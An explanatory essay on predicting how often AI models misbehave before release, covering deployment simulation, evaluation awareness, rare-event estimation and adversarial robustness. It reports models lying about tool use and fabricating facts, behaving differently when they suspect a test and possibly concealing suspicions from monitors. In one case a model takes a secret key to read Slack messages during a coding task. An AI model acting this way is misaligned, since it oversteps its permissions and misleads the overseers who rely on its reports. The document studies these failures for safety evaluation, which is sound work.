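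The forecasts therefore apply to ordinary text conversations by people who share their data. This definition excludes a law firm that uploads contracts to ChatGPT Enterprise and someone who opens a Temporary Chat to ask about an embarrassing symptom. The check after release used the same filters, so a close match between forecast and outcome is not evidence that the forecasts hold for the excluded users. A larger sample with the same filters would still leave them out.

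### Results for GPT-5.4

The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the rest concern deception, such as inventing the results of a search. The table gives rates for five of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
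| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The worst of the 20 forecasts was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

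Williams and colleagues also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Across all 60 forecasts, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5 and that the largest errors were roughly ten times that.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation with the real rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that simply repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both. (These four figures are a calculation from the paper's table.)

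### Predicting increases and decreases

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care most about which problems will get worse. OpenAI's usual guide is a set of challenging prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These prompts cover nine kinds of harmful content, so three releases give 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%). When the other kinds of misbehaviour are included, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

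Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were on extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the prompts score 7. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall from 56 to 38 per 100,000 but the real rate rose from 53 to 89.

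The 92% accuracy covers only rates that changed by a factor of 1.5. Nobody knows before release which rates those will be, so a developer cannot expect 92% of all predictions to be right. Over all 27 comparisons, Williams and colleagues report 20 correct predictions (74%) for the simulation and 16 (59%) for the prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% without mentioning that it covers only large changes.

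### The registered claims

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their predictions and tests to keep themselves from choosing a flattering analysis later. They predicted that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than either GPT-5.2's rates or an estimate from the challenging prompts. They made that estimate by fitting a line for each kind of content to the results of three earlier models.

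They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the outcome. If the forecast rate is p and graders label K of N replies, the loss per reply is

−[ K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p) ] / N

and a lower loss is better. They then averaged the difference in loss between two methods over all categories. If the methods were equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so they tried every combination of signs and counted how often the average favoured the simulation at least as strongly as it really did. That share is the p-value.

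The team registered forecasts on March 6, before the release. On April 20, after the release, they replaced these with forecasts from a more realistic simulation, and nobody looked at the outcomes until the next day. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods.

| | Better than GPT-5.2's rates | Better than challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 forecasts | 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
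| April 20 forecasts | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The results do not support the claim that the simulation beats the previous model's rates. The evidence that it beats the challenging prompts is better but not strong. The forecasts from before the release did not reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the researchers say the final figure does not count as confirmation, because they had seen the outcomes when they made the corrections.

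This score gives most weight to common failures, so a few categories largely determine the comparison with GPT-5.2's rates. The poor forecast for fabricated facts set the simulation back by more than its entire final deficit. One of the corrected mistakes was also in this category, where the team had entered GPT-5.2's rate as 74 instead of 267.7. Some of the labels may also be wrong. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations causes false positives for fabricated facts.

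Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It had a smaller error than the previous model's rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But dividing the categories this way puts the old rates at a disadvantage in the first group and an advantage in the second, because repeating an old rate is wrong by exactly the amount that the rate changed. So the simulation can detect some large changes that the old rates cannot, but it also adds errors where little has changed.

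### Finding misbehaviour that nobody had listed

The audit in step 3 is meant to catch problems that have no grader. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before the model was released. They know of no other significant new misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations they studied.

The researchers had also registered a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 3 of every 100,000 of GPT-5.4's replies, and the audit of its real conversations found none. The threshold comes from the sample size. At a rate of 2.86 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 replies should contain about 20 cases, and the chance of fewer than 10 is 0.5%. The researchers assumed that the audit finds any kind that occurs at least 10 times and that there are at most 10 new kinds to find, so the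 total chance of missing one is below 5%.

The forecast depends mostly on the first assumption, and the only evidence for it comes from one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about. Failures much rarer than the threshold need other methods, because even a sample of a million conversations will probably not contain a failure that occurs once in ten million.

### Where the errors came from

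A forecast can be wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues could separate the two by having it continue its own users' conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. The overall error is then a product:

forecast / real rate = [ r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4) ] × [ r(5.4 → 5.4) / real rate ]

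The first factor compares the same model in the same simulated setting on two sets of prefixes, so it measures the effect of using old conversations. The second compares the simulated and real settings on matching prefixes, so it measures the effect of the setting. As a made-up example, suppose the real rate is 20 per 100,000, the simulation with GPT-5.4's own prefixes gives 10, and the forecast from GPT-5.2's prefixes is 15. The old prefixes made the rate 1.5 times too high and the simulated setting halved it, so the errors partly cancel and the forecast is only 25% too low.

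For GPT-5.4, the setting caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error for calculator hacking. With a perfect setting, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users. They say they have since fixed this.

So in this test, assuming that next month's conversations would resemble last month's did less damage than simulating the product badly. These two sources of error overlap, though, because a chatbot with a browser also receives web pages and error messages. If the simulation gets these wrong, the model's inputs are unrealistic even when the user's words are real. Williams and colleagues also caution that their results come from successive GPT-5 models and don't show that the method would still work after a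 large change in what a model can do. If a model could suddenly do a week's work, people would probably start asking it for more than summaries.

The age of the prefixes matters too. The researchers drew them from a long period, partly to cover seasonal changes, but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have been better. The typical rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Some of that weekly variation may come from OpenAI changing the model's instructions during a deployment rather than from changes in what users asked.

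### Forecasts for later models

In the GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, OpenAI called the forecasts "still experimental" and acknowledged that they were sometimes significantly biased. By July it had more confidence in them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares two simulations, one in which GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, continues past conversations with GPT-5.5, and one in which GPT-5.5 continues its own. The ratio between the two models' harmful replies is still right if the simulations miss the same share of each model's, such as half, but it is wrong if they miss a larger share of one model's.

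The comparison predicted that harmful content overall would stay about the same, while sexual content would rise 40% and harmful replies about mental health would fall 40%. OpenAI also checked the setting by comparing simulated GPT-5.5 with real GPT-5.5, and found a median error of a factor of 1.2. This is a good result, but it measures only the setting, not the accuracy of the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol.

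OpenAI did not carry out step 5 for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since April to compare the old forecasts fairly with the real rates. In April, it estimated that 56 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.5 would break its harassment policy. In July, it estimated 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol but found no significant difference between the two models in that category, so most of the drop presumably comes from changes in the measurement. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old simulation and graders and running them again after release.

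### Conversations that a model takes for tests

The forecasts also depend on the model behaving in the simulation as it would with real users. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or take more risks because it believes nothing is real. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and an unrealistic prompt can trigger it.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness, its ability to recognize when it is being tested, in three ways. They gave complete conversations to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend). Finally, they searched for metagaming, any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. For comparison, they ran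 traditional evaluations, including mathematics competitions, coding tasks and scenarios that tempt a model to cheat.

| | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The classifier seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer as "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified as tests came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Deleting every conversation that looked like a test would therefore remove some of ChatGPT's real traffic.

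The similarity between 5.1% and 5.4% is good evidence that the simulation does not add obvious signs of a test. It is weaker evidence that a model could never tell the difference, because the classifier judged conversations one at a time instead of comparing simulated ones with real ones. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model has to continue from replies that another model wrote, and it might notice.

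Mentions of alignment tests and metagaming were rarer in the simulation than in real use. One reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models tend to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and implies that this happened less often in the simulation. If so, that would partly explain why the simulation looked less like a test.

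### Simulating the tools

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may call its tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs and contact other services. The files and services will have changed by the time anyone repeats the task. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also do the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They gave it several aids:

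- the original conversation, so that an identical command could get an identical result, including any failure;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a searchable database of past commands and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

They tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 continuing work that GPT-5.4 had begun. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw one real and one simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is close to chance. The higher figure may partly reflect a weak judge, although the researchers spent eight rounds improving both the simulator's instructions and the judge's.

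OpenAI has since used the method for a much more capable model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued 54,218 internal Codex tasks once. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

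Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The judge, now GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI considers the judge's result more informative than the comparison with the original traffic, because several models produced that traffic. But the mix of models does not explain the gap between Astra and Sol, because both worked on the same tasks.

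When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI also found almost identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated use. Both results support the method, but they depend on models writing down their suspicions. The same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra probably did behave better than Sol on these tasks, but some of the difference could come from suspicions it never wrote down.

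### WildChat as a substitute for recent conversations

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's conversations, but they can download WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to the release of their conversations. It is partly wrong as a definition of what people ask ChatGPT in 2026, because the chats are old, the users are volunteers, and few of the conversations involve tools.

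OpenAI measured how much this matters in two analyses of different models. In the paper, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts from these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

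An average error of a factor of 2.44 is surprisingly good for forecasts based on conversations two or three years old. Such forecasts can distinguish a problem that occurs in one reply in 500 from one that occurs in one in 50,000, but they are usually too coarse to show whether a new model is 30% worse than the last.

The companion analysis, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), adds GPT-5 and the older model o3, and covers 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In tests using WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate to real use, although the original chats came from models that did not do this. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new fault, as long as they contain requests that trigger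 it.

The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. These include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. The post reports errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 it reports across the eight misalignment categories, which include these six. A multiplicative error is never less than 1, so if both figures were plain averages, the average over the eight would be at least 28. The two figures probably come from different calculations, so the 37 is good evidence that agentic forecasts are worse but weaker evidence of how much worse.

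The cause is probably that WildChat has few long conversations and lacks the repositories and failed commands that an agent encounters. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. A researcher could give the longer conversations more weight, but that would not add the missing repositories and commands, just as reweighting an archive of clinic photographs cannot produce photographs taken with phones.

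Outsiders also lack access to the models' full reasoning, which AI companies generally keep private, but this had a fairly small effect on accuracy. In the paper, hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error for misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1, an increase that was not statistically significant. With the companion post's larger set of models, the error rose from 3.6 to 4.0. Hiding the reasoning hurt forecasts of concealed uncertainty most, presumably because graders can't tell from a confident answer alone whether the model had doubts.

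Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply showed any misalignment. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that invents high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). Ordinary chats may reveal something general about a model's safety. Sheahan and Carroll also raise the possibility that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

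OpenAI staff produced all of these results, and an outside group could repeat only part of the work. It could download WildChat, generate new replies through a company's API and forecast how often the model would misbehave. To check the forecast, it would need the real rates of misbehavior, which Sheahan and Carroll had because they work at OpenAI.

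## Rare and hostile inputs that a realistic sample misses

A test on realistic inputs can show that a failure is uncommon, but not that it never happens. Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs, and the developer tests it on n independent inputs from the deployment distribution. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A developer who sees no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n.

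If a random sample of a million conversations contains no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 per million. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 9.5% chance of appearing in a sample of that size (1 − e^−0.1). The developer would need 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in 10 million messages happens about 250 times a day. A test of a million messages that finds no failures cannot rule out 7,500 failures a day.

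*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without failing, if the tasks come independently from a stated operational profile. A model that fails on average once in a million tasks has a 37% chance of completing a million without a failure. The paper leaves out long conversations and agentic work, where one task affects the next. The 3/n bound also assumes independence, so a million messages from 10,000 heavy users are weaker evidence than a million from separate users. The bound further assumes that graders notice every failure. If they miss half, a test with no observed failures only shows that the failure rate is below about 6/n.

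The bound on the failure rate applies only to the distribution the sample came from, so a test with no failures on clinic photographs doesn't limit how often the system could fail on phone photographs.

### Importance sampling

A tester who suspects where the failures are can test more inputs from that region and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability of an input in use and q(x) is its probability in the test, then

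failure rate = E_{x∼q}[ fail(x) × p(x) / q(x) ]

where fail(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight of the input.

Suppose that patients take one photograph in 1,000 under coloured light, and that the skin classifier gives a confident wrong answer for 10% of these photographs and for none of the others. The true rate of confident mistakes is then one in 10,000, so a random sample of 1,000 photographs would probably reveal no confident mistakes. The developer instead tests 500 photographs taken under coloured light and 500 taken under other light.

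| | Coloured light | Other light |
|---|---|---|
| Share in use (p) | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share in the test (q) | 50% | 50% |
| Weight (p/q) | 0.002 | 1.998 |

The test turns up about 50 confident mistakes, each with a weight of 0.002. Dividing their total weight by 1,000 photographs gives the correct value, 0.0001.

The developer still needs to know the natural distribution, because the weights depend on it. If coloured light accounts for 1% of photographs in use, the same 50 mistakes imply a rate of one in 1,000. The developer cannot tell from the test results which figure is right, because the developer chose how many photographs in coloured light to include. Any input that the definition excludes has p(x) = 0, so its weight is zero however badly the model handles it.

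The test distribution also has to include every kind of natural input on which the model fails, or the estimate will be too low. Even with full coverage, a failure where none was expected can account for most of the estimate. A single confident mistake among the 500 ordinary photographs would add 0.002, 20 times as much as all the coloured ones together.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used a program to find which inputs make a model fail. They varied the names and numbers in nine school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. The program starts by sampling every version with equal probability, checks which names and numbers occur in the failures, makes those more likely in the next round, and repeats. The failures were highly concentrated. On one problem, about 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a fraction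 in the question was 2/7.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, this cut the number of model runs needed for the same precision by a factor of 156. For another model and problem, the factor was under four. But the program cannot learn until it finds a failure, and Kim and colleagues left out cases where failures were too rare for their budget. Their natural distribution was also simple to state, because they made every version equally likely. Real pupils may meet 2/7 more or less often than that, which would change the failure rate.

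Some failures depend on chance in the model's reply rather than on the input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often they occur, using importance sampling from a version of the model steered towards bad replies. For rates of flattery and made-up facts, this method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. A developer can use it to estimate how risky a given prompt is, but not how often users will send it.

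### Low probability estimation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied failures too rare for ordinary sampling to measure. They call the problem low probability estimation. Let D be a distribution of inputs x, and let M be a language model that always returns the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the highest score. For a chosen token t, the task is to estimate

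Pr_{x∼D}[ M(x) = t ]

with a limited number of model runs. The token t stands in for some output that a developer wants to avoid.

They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial distributions in which each token is independent of the others. One consists of English words in random order. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method 65,536 model runs. Ordinary sampling with that many runs would almost always give an estimate of zero.

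They compared four methods:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) estimates how much each possible input token raises the score of t, and makes the helpful ones more common. It treats each position in the input separately.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs. It changes one token at a time and favours inputs that give t a high score, so it can find combinations that ITGIS misses.
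- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) does not look for an input that produces t. It records the model's internal activations on random inputs and splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real sets would give 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce t.
- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a bell curve to the gap between the score of t and the highest score, and uses the curve's tail as the estimate.

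The two importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, did best, followed by QLD. GLD was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, which Wu and Hilton attribute to interactions between tokens.

The ranking depends on how one scores the errors. Wu and Hilton score an estimate r of a true probability p with the penalty p/r − ln(p/r) − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Many estimates were zero, so they first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in real use.

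Parulekar and Liu scored the methods on the same benchmark without this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate. Their own method, which searches through activations instead of inputs, did best on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates carried similar penalties. QLD beat it when the penalty for underestimates was much larger. A hospital would presumably prefer the method that overestimates, unless false alarms left it too little time for real problems.

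None of this shows that the methods work on a modern chatbot. The models were tiny, and a developer who feared one particular token could block it. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the failures people worry about involve long replies or actions in the world. They suggest using a separate generative model to define more realistic inputs.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often much larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give extremely long replies, which are rare but expensive to generate. At each stage, their method keeps the prompts with the longest replies, then makes variations of them whose replies are at least as long as the shortest reply kept. If five stages each keep the top 10%, and 20% of the final group reach the target length, the estimated probability is 0.1^5 × 0.2, or 2 in a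 million.

OpenAI's deployment simulation, which samples directly from real conversations, cannot measure events that rare. But Eshra and colleagues gain their precision by replacing real conversations with a distribution that is easy to calculate with. Their program draws random numbers and uses another language model to convert them into tokens, and the estimates changed substantially when they used a different model for this step. They present the results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

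### When the developer has only samples

A formula can specify random English words but not what people will ask a chatbot next month. The post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* discusses this difficulty. Researchers at ARC, the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, want to use a model's internal structure to calculate how often it will fail catastrophically, without waiting for a failure to turn up in a test. They usually assume a known input distribution, but the one they care about is closer to "plausible inputs for GPT-6", for which they would have only examples.

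The post suggests assuming a general form for the distribution and estimating the details from the examples. In the simplest case, the inputs are single numbers from a bell curve with a known width but an unknown centre. The researcher estimates the centre from the examples, then calculates the model's average behaviour over the whole curve. As examples are added, the error shrinks at the same rate as with ordinary sampling, but it is smaller for any given number of examples.

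ARC distrusts the assumption that a model's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour, but the post accepts a similar assumption about people's questions. The reason it gives is that training has shaped the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while people's questions have not been shaped for that purpose. A researcher can therefore count how many people ask for homework help, but has to study the model's internals to know what it will do.

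The argument is reasonable for homework questions but weaker for messages from people who are trying to fool the model. Examples also provide little information about rare inputs. A sample of a million conversations will usually not include a request that makes up one in 10 million, so the estimate of its frequency has to come from the assumed form of the distribution. ARC admits in its post that it has spent very little time on these problems.

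### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast failures in a large deployment from a small test, without modelling the inputs in detail. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once, so these probabilities provide information even when no reply in the test was bad.

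A harmful reply can be likely across many queries even when no single query is especially dangerous. If users send 100,000 queries and each has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

To forecast the most dangerous query in a larger set, Jones and colleagues extrapolate how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. In their model, the logarithm of that probability shrinks towards zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold. If, to use made-up numbers, the highest probability expected is 0.1% among 100 queries and 1% among 1,000, the base-10 logarithms are −3 and −2, so the factor is 2/3. Multiplying by 2/3 again gives −1.33 for 10,000 queries, a probability of 4.6%. For 100,000 queries, the probability is about 13%. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries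 in the test.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tested its forecasting method on Claude models from 2024, with queries that another model had written to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. When the method used a test of 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the paper's method.

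The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ. They note that attackers may change their queries in response to the model and that users may give it new kinds of tasks. They also tested deployments only up to a thousand times the size of the test. They expect the trend to continue to billions of queries, but generating enough queries to check would be too expensive.

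### What an attacker can do

A person who wants the skin classifier to fail will choose photographs deliberately rather than at random. *Adversarial examples* are inputs designed to make a model fail. In 2018, many researchers were building defences against one kind, images with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that this rarely matched what real attackers would do. They wanted researchers to start from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. They sorted attackers by which inputs they could submit.

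| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody can notice | None that they found compelling |
| A given input, with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Email spam |
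| Anything at all | A stolen phone with face recognition |

Researchers often justified work on tiny changes to images with the example of someone altering a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes less skill and works every time. Wind also knocks signs over, so a car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They doubt that a classifier is better if it resists invisible changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

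A patient who darkens a mole with an eyebrow pencil can also submit anything that looks like a real photograph, including one of someone else's mole. A developer who tested only invisible pixel changes would miss both tricks.

An attacker who adapts to the defence is harder to represent with a fixed distribution. Gilmer and colleagues note that if attackers choose a method without looking at the model, their method defines a distribution that the defender can sample and train on. If the method depends on the model, each change to the model also changes the attacks. The 3/n bound gives little reassurance here, because the attacker can keep trying. If each new version of a photograph has a 1% chance of fooling the classifier, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Limiting the number of uploads per patient may help more than a small improvement in the classifier.

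### When a search optimises against a judge

The attackers discussed so far are people with limited time. Some AI safety researchers worry more about automated searches. Suppose an AI system generates plans, a second model (the judge) scores them, and the system carries out the plan with the highest score. The judge may be right on nearly every plan a person would write and still be unsafe in this role.

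Suppose one plan in a million is terrible but scores higher than any good plan. If the system generates a single random plan, it has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing one of these. If it generates ten and picks the highest-scoring one, the chance is one in 100,000. With 10 million plans, it is 99.995%. The judge is equally accurate in all three cases, but a larger search is more likely to select a plan that the judge has wrongly scored highly. A search that also adjusts plans to raise their scores can leave the range of natural plans, much as the search for the most probable images produced cartoons.

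Even when every input is natural, errors can be hard to find by sampling and easy to find by searching. In *Adversarial Spheres*, another 2018 paper led by Gilmer, a network learned to tell whether a point came from the inner or outer of two nested spheres. It made no errors on 10 million random points, which puts its error rate below about 3 in 10 million. A search still found points on the spheres that the network misclassified.

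This argument conflicts with realistic threat models less than it seems to. A search with full access to a judge is equivalent to an attacker who can submit anything the system can generate, as in the last row of the table. Testing only on real uploads makes sense for the skin classifier, provided that they include what dishonest patients send. It makes less sense for a reward model used to train a chatbot, because training pushes the chatbot towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

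One remedy, called adversarial training, is to find the judge's errors and train it on them. This requires someone to label the strange inputs correctly, and people make mistakes on those too. Wu and Hilton also note that a model trained against one search method often remains vulnerable to others.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research tried adversarial training in 2022 on a task where ordinary reliability was already high (Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*). A language model continued short stories, and a classifier rejected continuations in which someone got injured. The researchers set the classifier to reject anything even slightly doubtful.

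On ordinary story prompts, the classifier cut the share of continuations with injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%, close to the smallest measurable rate. Contractors trying to fool it needed about 20 minutes to find a failure, or 13 minutes with a software tool that suggested changes. At a failure rate of 0.003%, someone reading random continuations at ten seconds each would need about 93 hours, on average, to find one failure.

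The researchers then trained the classifier on failures that people and tools had found. The time contractors needed to find a failure roughly doubled, to 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it. Performance on ordinary prompts did not change, so testing only on those would have missed the improvement. The classifier was harder to fool but still far from secure against someone willing to spend a few hours. These models are old, and the times would be different today, but the experiment shows that a low failure rate on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that a model can withstand a deliberate search for failures.

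### Systems that do not look for the judge's errors

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against building agents that aim for a high score from a judge, because they can raise their score by finding the judge's mistakes. He considers making the judge robust the wrong goal, and doubts that anyone can build one that withstands a powerful search over all possible plans.

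Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about his mother judging that he works hard. Only the second child would benefit from a way to fool her. In the same way, an agent that cares about patients' health could use a judge's opinion as advice without looking for plans that the judge overrates.

This would remove the incentive behind the search, but developers would need a way to give an agent such goals and to check that they had succeeded. Training can also select for the judge's errors without the agent intending it, if the developer rewards replies that a flawed reward model overrates. A more modest step is to limit the search. In the example with the plans, choosing among ten instead of 10 million reduces the risk from near certainty to one in 100,000, but it also misses some better plans.

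### Descriptions in place of inputs

Adversarial training also fails when nobody can produce the dangerous input. A model might behave well until it receives a message containing the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number that no one can currently factor. A tester cannot write that message, even though it is easy to describe.

Paul Christiano proposed using such descriptions in 2019, and Evan Hubinger developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). An adversary describes a set of inputs, and an overseer estimates how the model would behave if it received one of them. Training then reduces the product

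Pr(input fits the description) × Pr(model fails | input fits the description)

where the first probability refers to inputs in deployment. This still requires an input distribution, since a description that no deployment input could fit contributes nothing. But an overseer can give a rough probability for a described event without having a single example of it.

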